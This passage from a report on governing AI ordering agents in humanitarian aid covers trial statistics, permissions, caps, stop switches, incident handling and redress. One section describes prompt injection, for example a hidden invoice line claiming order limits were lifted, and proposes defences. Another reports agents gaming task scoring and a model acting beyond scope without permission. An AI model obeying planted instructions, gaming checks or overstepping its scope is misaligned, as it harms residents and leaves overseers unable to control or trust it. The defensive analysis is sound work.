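That is too optimistic, because the five orders on any evening use the same population figure and the same software, so an error in one will often be an error in all. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ runs from 0, if cases in a group are unrelated, to 1, if they always succeed or fail together. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 750 orders count as about 250 independent orders, and the bound rises to 1.2%. With ρ = 1, they count as 150, and the bound is 2%.

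The season is a bigger problem, because all 150 evenings had firm roads and steady demand. When the rains come, trucks get stuck, some families collect water from their roofs and others lose the stream they were using. The system may mishandle these changes. The record covers only one season, so it counts as a single trial of how the system copes with different seasons. For n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

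The record can therefore justify unattended orders on dry evenings with fresh readings and no large arrivals. From the first heavy rain, a person should approve the orders again until there is a record for wet evenings. Staff can shorten the wait by running last year's wet-season readings through the system, provided it was not trained on them.

An organisation cannot test how a system handles rare emergencies by counting real cases. A settlement that floods once in five years would take 1,500 years to produce 300 floods. Practice runs with false readings, such as a tank stuck at "full" or a population entered twice, test only whether the operating limits hold when the system is wrong. For the emergency itself, the organisation needs either a fixed rule that people set beforehand, as with the flood siren, or a person on duty.

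### Wildfires and damaged buildings

*What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026), an article for the Humanitarian Practice Network, describes an Australian trial of software that searched satellite and drone images for early signs of fire in forests that crews could rarely patrol. Responders compared its output with what they saw on the ground over several fire seasons, and their confidence grew gradually. Cloud, smoke and uneven image quality made detection less accurate, so errors probably clustered on smoky days, when there were the most fires to find.

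Crews had to verify alarms on the ground before anyone acted on them. These checks find false alarms but not missed fires. To estimate how many fires the software misses, someone also has to visit places where it reported no fire.

The damage-mapping systems in the same article compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and mark buildings that appear changed. They can mistake shadows, debris and changes in vegetation for damage, and they are less reliable where buildings differ from those in their training data. Utkar concludes that local experts must review the maps before anyone uses them. A count of correctly classified buildings would be as misleading as the 750 tank orders. If the software classifies 3,000 buildings correctly in one city, those buildings may share the same set of images, angle of sunlight and style of roof, so the count is weak evidence of how well it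 will work in the next city.

Utkar is a content writer at Omdena, a company that runs AI projects of this kind, and gives no error rates, but the account does suggest where unattended execution could start. Software that detects a possible fire could reasonably send a drone for a closer look without human approval, since a wasted flight does little harm and the new pictures help show whether there is a fire. Sending a fire crew on the same signal could take the crew away from a real fire.

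### Limits in the ordering system

Some errors will remain after any trial, however long, and technical limits determine how much harm they can do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The first of the report's ten principles is "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The water system's login should let it order loads from one contractor for five named tanks, but not add a contractor, change a price or open the register of households.

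The ordering software should enforce these limits, because a language-model agent might not follow an instruction to order no more than 36 loads. If the software rejects the 37th load, the limit holds whatever the agent does.

Software that places orders should not be able to pay for them, just as accountants divide those jobs among people. If an agent books 60 trucks by mistake but a storekeeper has to confirm each delivery before finance pays, the organisation can still catch the error before it pays. If the agent can also confirm deliveries and pay invoices, the mistake costs $4,800 at $80 a load, and the accounts look normal.

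Both a per-order cap and a daily cap are necessary. Suppose the contractor's confirmation gets lost and the system resends an order for six loads every ten minutes from ten at night until four in the morning. It would send 36 orders totaling 216 loads, worth $17,280. A cap of ten loads per order would not block any of them, but a daily cap of 36 loads would stop the system after the sixth order.

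A log should record what the system received, which version of the software was running, which rule or reason led to the order, and what happened next. It has to be kept where the system can't edit it. When a fixed rule triggers an order, the logged reason is the actual cause, but a language model's logged reason is more text from the same model and may not match what produced the action, so the inputs and orders are better evidence. McElhinney and colleagues call for people to review agents' action logs every month, even in the lowest risk tier.

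Staff have to be able to stop the system without relying on the agent or calling the supplier. The simplest way is a switch that cancels the system's login, so that the contractor's software rejects anything it sends. The duty officer also needs a list of orders already on their way and a default order, such as the standard 30 loads, to replace those the system will no longer send. Otherwise the officer would hesitate to stop the software, because doing so would leave 20,000 people without water. Staff should test the switch at every review by actually cutting off the system.

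Whether an order can be reversed depends mostly on contracts and timing. If the contractor accepts free cancellations until four in the morning, the agency has six hours to correct an order sent at ten the night before. For stock orders, an agency could negotiate a one-day cancellation period. If an order cannot be reversed, a lower cap is the only remaining protection.

### Messages that mislead an agent

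Outsiders can plant instructions in the messages a language-model agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Madigan explains in *Responsible AI in Humanitarian Delivery* that this works because the model receives its developers' instructions and its users' text through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them.

A supplier's invoice might include a line in white text on a white page, invisible to a person, stating that the agency has lifted its order limits and that the agent should book the full fleet. A recipient might send a message telling the agent to mark their household as urgent. A contractor might also cause harm unintentionally by forwarding an old email thread that includes last month's "please cancel Thursday", and the agent may then cancel this Thursday's water delivery.

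Filters that look for suspicious text help, but somebody can usually find wording that gets through. It is safer to separate reading messages from placing orders. A language model with no access to orders reads the message and fills in a short form with the date, tank, quantity and unit. Ordinary software then checks the form against the operating limits and either places the order or passes it to a person. The form has no field for "ignore the limits", so a hidden instruction can at worst put a wrong value in a permitted field. New bank details should never be taken from a message, and staff should confirm them by phoning a number they already had.

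A contractor can still overstate his deliveries under this arrangement, so tank readings are still needed to detect this. Madigan notes that false information, such as manipulated satellite images or conflict data, can also corrupt the training data of predictive models, and recommends using several independent sources.

### How reliable agents are in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the best-known figures. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate the longest task that an agent can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of around 50 minutes with a 50% success rate. At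 an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit was about 15 minutes.

Agents have since become much more capable, but the gap between their 50% and 80% time horizons remains. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. It adds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which implies that the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

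Even 80% would be far too low for ordering water, since it means six wrong orders in a 30-day month. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and an invented agent shows how quickly the usable length shrinks along such a curve. Suppose the agent manages ten-hour tasks half the time and two-hour tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of five. The length at success rate s is then

10 hours / 5^(logit(s) / logit(0.8)), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

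This gives about 20 minutes at 95% and about three minutes at 99%. The exact figures are unreliable because they are extrapolated far beyond the data, but they show why a long horizon at 50% is not evidence of near-perfect work on short tasks.

Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, because the agent had met the scoring criteria without properly doing the task. An ordering agent could fail similarly by marking an order "confirmed" when the contractor had never replied.

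A newer model can be worse at staying within limits even when it is better at completing tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but could carry on without asking the user's permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it had judged to be out of scope (Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

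Nearly two months later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) cites the company's claims about better slides and spreadsheets but no test of whether the new model stays in scope. It also reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, so the company did not rely on the models' good behaviour alone.

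These findings don't count against a fixed formula that orders 28 loads. The formula can't work around obstacles or use other tools, and its record at the site is better evidence of its reliability than any test of software agents. If an agent writes to the contractor or reads his replies, the findings are a reason to put the limits outside the agent, to check deliveries against tank levels instead of the agent's own report, and to keep its task short. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step job correctly only about 90% of the time.

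These figures will probably be out of date soon, since Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the 50% horizon. But an agency loses little by waiting, because it can run each new model alongside its staff and check whether the results have improved at its own site.

### When an action goes back to a person

Permission to act unattended rests on a record from particular conditions, so it should end when those conditions do. The events that call for a review under SAFE AI, from a model update to complaints, are a good guide to when that has happened. But a review alone is too slow for an unattended action, because the orders would keep going out while people arranged a meeting. The order should return to human approval first. For the invented settlement, the rules might be:

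| Event | Immediate change | What restores unattended orders |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or someone changes its instructions | A person approves every order | The new version gets the last 300 logged cases right, followed by two weeks with a veto period |
| A sensor type or data feed changes | A person approves orders for the tanks concerned | Two weeks of readings that match hand measurements |
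| Many people arrive or leave | A person approves every order | A new head count and a clean record at the new size |
| Fighting comes closer | A person decides on each delivery | Open roads, working sensors and a fresh review of the limits |
| Someone reports a dry tap or missing water | A person approves orders for that tank | Staff find the cause and fix it |
| The system exceeds its permissions, the log has a gap or the stop fails a test | Staff switch the system off | A repair, then the whole sequence from the beginning |

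Software can automatically withdraw its own permission to run unattended when it detects a new version number or a missing reading. But a supplier that hosts the model may change it without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. Every night, the agency can also run ten old cases with known answers and stop the orders if any answer changes.

SAFE AI notes that frontline staff and affected communities are most often the first to see signs such as displacement, fear or a dry tap. It treats a warning that fails to reach a decision-maker in time as a failure of governance, however good the monitoring technology. The attendant at the taps therefore needs a phone number that reaches someone who can withdraw the permission the same day. One credible report should be enough to withdraw it, because having a person approve a single tank's order for a few days takes minutes.

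Most of these events happen when staff are busiest, so only the automated actions an event affects should return to approval. If 6,000 people arrive overnight and every automated action in the programme returns to approval at once, the duty officer gets a queue that nobody can check properly. New arrivals make the water order unreliable, but the tablet store can go on reordering within its limits if its stock record is still right. Before it automates anything, the agency should also work out how many approvals an officer would face on the worst day, and it should keep enough trained people to handle them.

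An action that keeps returning to human approval needs a different decision. McElhinney and colleagues list five possible outcomes of a review: continue, adjust how staff use the system, send the problem to the supplier, pause the system, or retire it. If the water order has returned to approval four times in one rainy season, the engineer is already doing most of the work and may as well place the order herself until the rains end.

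## Answering for errors

When an error gets past the tests and limits, someone has to correct it and answer for it. Suppose the agency with the invented water system copies it to a second settlement, home to 12,000 people. At 15 litres each, they need 180 cubic metres a day, or 18 truckloads, which the software orders unattended every evening. One Sunday, the organisation that keeps the refugee register sends its monthly population file. The file counts only 8,000 people because the register lists the other 4,000 as "pending" while they wait for new identity cards. A covering email mentions this, but the software reads only the number and orders 12 loads.

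- Monday: each person gets 10 litres on average. By noon two tanks are dry and a tap attendant phones the agency's hotline, where a clerk files the call under "queues" for the weekly report.
- Tuesday: the manager's screen still shows 15 litres per person, because it relies on the same wrong file.
- Wednesday: a nurse phones the water engineer because the clinic has nothing to wash with.
- Thursday: the engineer drives out, counts the users at one tap and finds the error. She orders 18 loads by hand that evening, and they arrive on Friday.

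Over the four days, 24 loads fail to arrive, a total shortfall of 20 litres per person. At $80 a load, the agency has spent $1,920 less than it should have, so its accounts show a saving.

### Who could have stopped it

Several people made this possible. The supplier's software used to hold any order more than 20% below the previous one until a person checked it. An update the month before reset that limit to 50%, and the supplier told nobody. The programme manager copied the system to the new site without the minimum delivery that protected the first settlement. At the new site, that minimum would have been 15 loads. The accountable owner, the named person who answers for what the system does, let it run unattended without a trial there. Senior management had cut the hotline to one part-time clerk, and the donor had paid for trucks and software but not for monitoring.

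| Party | What it controlled | What it owes now |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Whom the file counts | A corrected file the same day, with "pending" people in a column that software can read |
| Supplier | The update and its settings | The old limit back, notice of every change, and its share of the cost |
| Programme manager | Which limits the new site had | Full deliveries at once, and an honest account of what was left out |
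| Accountable owner | Permission to run unattended | An explanation to residents, redress, and a decision on whether the system continues |
| Senior management | Hotline staffing and the owner's powers | Money for redress and for staff who can pass on a call the same day |
| Donor | What the grant paid for | Money for monitoring, and no penalty for reporting the error |

Blame can't be divided among the parties by percentage, because the shares of the harm add up to more than 100%. A correct file would have prevented the whole shortfall, and the old 20% limit probably would have too. The minimum delivery would have halved it. The clerk's failure to pass on Monday's call had nothing to do with AI, but with that message the engineer could have corrected that evening's order, and the shortfall would have been six loads instead of 24. The four failures therefore account for 100%, 100%, 50% and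 75% of the harm, or 325% in all.

The division hardly matters to the residents, who need one organisation to answer for all of it. That should be the agency, because it chose the supplier, relied on the register and let the software place orders unattended. It can recover money from the others afterwards. Donors also have a part. McElhinney and colleagues advise them to look for signs of harm themselves, such as complaints that never reach the people who run a system, and to treat it as a gap when people and software share responsibility that no one has clearly assigned.

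### Adding a signature

Suppose the order had needed human approval. A duty officer finds it on his phone on Sunday evening among forty others. The screen shows "12 loads, 15 litres per person, all tanks normal", and he approves it, as he does on the next three evenings. The residents still get 10 litres, for the same reasons. But the log now has his name beside each order, so anyone who begins an inquiry from the log will look at him first.

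*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One case is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators trusted the light, and many people blamed them for the accident. The duty officer's "15 litres per person" can mislead in the same way.

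The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* summarises her argument and connects it to human approval. Keeping a "human in the loop" is supposed to guarantee that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but in practice control is spread across many people and organisations.

It is fair to hold a signer responsible only to the extent that he had the information, time and power to do something else. The officer could not tell from this screen that 4,000 people were missing. If it had shown that the population fell from 12,000 to 8,000 overnight, and he had ten minutes and the engineer's number, he would deserve some of the blame for approving the order anyway. Other people would still be responsible for the supplier's silence, the missing minimum and the understaffed hotline. If signing shifted all the responsibility to the signer, a manager would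 also have little reason to fix the screen.

The reply to Elish is that spreading responsibility across many parties can leave no one responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Each of the six parties in the water case can truthfully say that others could have prevented the error, and the residents can wait a long time while the parties blame each other. So someone has to be named as responsible for the system before anything goes wrong.

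These positions conflict less than they seem to, because answering for an error is different from being to blame for it. The owner has to explain, correct and make good every error, including those that nobody could have foreseen. Whether anyone deserves discipline depends on what that person knew and could have done. It is fair to give one person such a broad duty only if they have the power to carry it out. McElhinney and colleagues want the named person to have authority to pause, modify or retire the system. An owner without that authority would take the blame for errors they had no power to prevent. A practical check is whether the owner can stop tonight's order, and pay for emergency water tomorrow, without asking anyone.

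### What has to exist before launch

The agency needs six things in place before the first unattended order:

- an accountable owner, with a deputy who has the same powers
- a written grant of authority for each action
- a record of who decided what, including who set each limit and who later changed it
- an incident plan
- pause conditions, with the names of the people who can invoke them
- notice to the people affected, in a form and language they use

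The written grant is the least familiar of these. For the second settlement it might read:

> The water system may order 15 to 20 loads a day for these three tanks, from this contractor, until 31 March. It may not use a population figure that differs from the last one by more than 10%. The owner or her deputy may withdraw this permission at any time.

The file with 8,000 people would have stopped automatic ordering that Sunday. A permission that names the tanks also doesn't cover any others. Copying the program to another settlement takes an afternoon, but somebody would have to write and sign a new permission before it could order anything there.

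SAFE AI puts most of this in the Transparency Card, a running record of what a system is for, who answers for it, what its limits are and what has gone wrong. McElhinney and colleagues provide a lean version for low-risk internal tools, which should take less than an hour to fill in, and a full one for everything else. They ask agencies to publish a summary before launch, because people who first hear of a system when it is already running can't object in time. They also offer a good test of whether the card is accessible, which is whether a frontline worker could share it with a resident in ordinary conversation. Agencies must update the card after every incident, even if the system stays the same.

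The card's weakness is that the agency fills it in. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that organisations using the framework still monitor themselves and approve their own systems. They plan an independent audit function for a second phase, but it is not operating. Their web page for the August 2026 version still describes independent assurance as the next step.

In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, the briefing that preceded the framework, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue that outside assurance would change the question after a failure from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" That would protect staff from unfair blame and give agencies a reason to meet the standard. But "we followed the standard" would be a poor answer to the 12,000 residents, because an agency can follow every rule and still owe them water.

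### What the supplier has to sign

Only a contract can oblige a supplier to warn its customers before an update, and the agency has most leverage before it signs. McElhinney and colleagues list the minimum terms for an aid agency. The ones that bear on the water case are:

- notice of material changes to the model, data or system
- a right to audit the running system during the contract and after it ends
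- defined liability for AI errors that harm the people affected
- exit rights, including the agency's data in a usable format
- penalties for serious breaches

They would treat a supplier's refusal as a reason not to buy. A large agency might manage that, but a local charity using a big technology company's standard product usually has to accept the terms or go without. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that agencies band together to press such companies.

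Aid organisations often get AI features without negotiating over them. In *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, Coppi (2026) found from 70 interviews across aid, government, universities and business that these features mostly arrive through updates and add-ons to products the organisations already have. A purchasing department that compares prices only once, at the start, never sees them. Coppi advises treating any outside digital system as one that may contain AI features, especially if nobody can audit it. For the owner of an ordering system, that means reading the notes that come with each update and retesting the limits, whatever the supplier says has changed.

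Liability clauses also cover less than they appear to. Suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the annual fee is $6,000 and a faulty update misdirects $200,000 in cash aid, the agency recovers at most 3% of the loss. A household usually can't claim under the contract, because it is between the supplier and the agency. The agency should therefore compensate the people affected before trying to recover money from the supplier.

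### The first day of an incident

SAFE AI counts an event as an incident if somebody credibly suspects that an AI system has harmed people's access to aid, so the attendant's call on Monday would qualify. McElhinney and colleagues set out eight steps for handling an incident. Staff log the suspicion without waiting for certainty, tell the accountable owner, judge how many people it affects, and protect those people. They investigate only after that, with an independent reviewer if the incident is at least medium severity and the system is in one of the two higher tiers. They then inform the community, write the report, and decide whether to resume, change, pause or close the system.

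The order of these steps matters more than their number, because an agency that investigates first will leave people short while it looks for the cause. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause can take weeks and says every AI system needs a plan beforehand for what to do with the system in the meantime. For the second settlement, the plan could be as short as cancelling the system's login, ordering 18 loads by hand, and counting people at the taps.

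SAFE AI's deadline for reporting incidents is too long for the water order. Staff have 24 hours to tell the owner about an incident in a higher-tier system, and 48 hours in the lowest tier. If the clerk had used the full 24 hours, the owner would have heard at noon on Tuesday, after Monday evening's order had gone out, and the residents would have had two days of short supply instead of one. It is better to require staff to tell the owner before the system next acts. That could be weeks away for a monthly payment list, but for the water order it is eight o'clock the same evening.

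### Putting it right

To seek redress, the people affected first need to know that software was involved. Otherwise a resident will reasonably blame the truck driver or the tap attendant. SAFE AI extends this right to know to people who never use the system, which includes everyone who drinks from the tanks. A short notice on a board at each tap could say that a computer program works out the daily delivery, that each person should get at least 15 litres, and whom to call if the tank runs dry.

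The call has to reach a person who can act on it. A hotline clerk who can only open a ticket adds a delay. On Thursday afternoon the engineer already knew what was wrong, and six extra trucks would have cost $480. If she could have spent that without a countersignature, the shortage would have ended that day. When a family is missing from a food list, whoever answers should be able to issue this week's ration before checking the records. Some people will take advantage of this, but wrongly issuing one ration does far less harm than leaving a family hungry for a week.

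Making up the loss is harder than correcting the figure. Twenty-four extra loads over the following week would let people wash clothes and refill containers, but wouldn't make up for the drinking water they lacked earlier. The agency should also ask the clinic to watch for diarrhoea and repay families who bought water from vendors. It shouldn't require receipts, because vendors don't give them.

Cash is easier to restore, but paying the missed amount may not be enough. Suppose a household wrongly loses $50 a month for three months and borrows $50 at the start of each month, at 10% simple interest a month. By the end it owes $15, $10 and $5 in interest on the three loans, so a back-payment of $150 leaves it $30 worse off than if there had been no error. An agency could add a flat percentage to every late payment, which would be rough but quicker than examining each family's debts.

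### People who never complain

If the agency texts its hotline number to everyone on the register, the 4,000 "pending" residents in the water case won't receive it. The gap in the register that made the order wrong therefore also keeps the error out of the complaints system.

This distorts what an agency learns from complaints. Suppose 1,000 households qualify for cash aid but get none. Software removed 200 from the list, and the other 800 were never on it. A removed household knows it has lost something, so perhaps one in four complains. A household that was never listed may not know the programme exists, or may assume it didn't qualify, so perhaps one in a hundred complains. The agency receives 50 complaints from removed households and eight from the others. It will probably conclude that removals are the main fault, although they make up only a fifth of the errors.

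People who know about a complaints line may also doubt it is worth using. McElhinney and colleagues describe research in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, which found that organisations had sometimes ignored residents' answers after consulting them.

An agency has to search for unlisted people, for example by visiting 100 households chosen at random from the whole settlement, whether or not they are on the list. If 12 of them qualify but receive nothing, the true share is probably between 6% and 20%. In a settlement of 5,000 households, that means 300 to 1,000 families, whereas the complaints file would have shown eight.

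### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was not a humanitarian program, but it is one of the most thoroughly investigated failures of automation in public benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and then properly claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights without work. The government then demanded money back, and people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

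In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that its income averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against the method in individual cases. The department accepted those rulings without appealing but kept using the method on everyone else. Any redress system that settles complaints one at a time runs this risk, because each correction can look like proof that the safeguards work. A second complaint with the same cause should therefore lead someone to examine the rule behind both.

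The remedies came from the courts. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds of about A$720 million. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to a review and a plain-language explanation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the software's rules.

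Blame went beyond the staff who answered the phones. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. So investigators can trace responsibility beyond the nearest operator if they have the power to demand documents and several years to read them.

### When people cannot sue

The Australians who got their money back could sue their government, but families whom a UN agency wrongly leaves off a food list generally cannot sue, because the UN has legal immunity. The convention that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide an appropriate way to settle private disputes, but the UN largely decides which disputes count as private.

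A case from Haiti that didn't involve software shows how much depends on that decision. Cholera broke out there in 2010 near a base of UN peacekeepers and killed about 10,000 people. In 2013 the UN declared the victims' claims "not receivable", and American courts upheld its immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and proposed a package of about $400 million, but relied on voluntary contributions, which raised only a small part of it.

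The immunity protects aid operations from hostile governments, which could otherwise use their own courts to stop an operation or seize its records. But an agency that can't be sued needs a substitute for the courts, such as a panel outside the programme's chain of command, with a deadline for each case and the power to order back-payment from a fund set aside beforehand. Ordinary charities have no such immunity, though few people in a camp could afford a lawyer to sue them.

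Governments also deliver aid or control access to it, and international humanitarian law binds them in war. In a July 2026 paper from Harvard Law School, *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba ask when a state may rely on AI for this work. Their premise is that the law assigns responsibility to people acting for a party to the conflict, never to machines. An official who relies on AI must therefore still know the legal obligation, intend in good faith to fulfil it, and be able to question the software's output.

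They suggest that a government identify the obligations and aims at stake, the thinking those obligations require, and the part of that thinking the AI would do. It should also ask whether this use of AI would help or harm the humanitarian purpose, and whether the responsible official could still exercise judgement. They apply these questions to two invented cases and deliberately reach no general verdict. They note that there are few public examples of states relying heavily on AI for such work.

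The framework rules out the excuse that the software decided. It is less clear about who answers when an official had no real chance to judge, and a standard based on one person's state of mind could put the blame on the nearest officer. In one of the invented cases, a facial-recognition app checks people at a food distribution against a list. Lewis and Wiheba write that officials may need to recognise when a failed match should not lead to exclusion. An official at the gate can act on that judgement only if the government has authorised her to hand over the food anyway. If it hasn't, the government should answer for the person she turns away.
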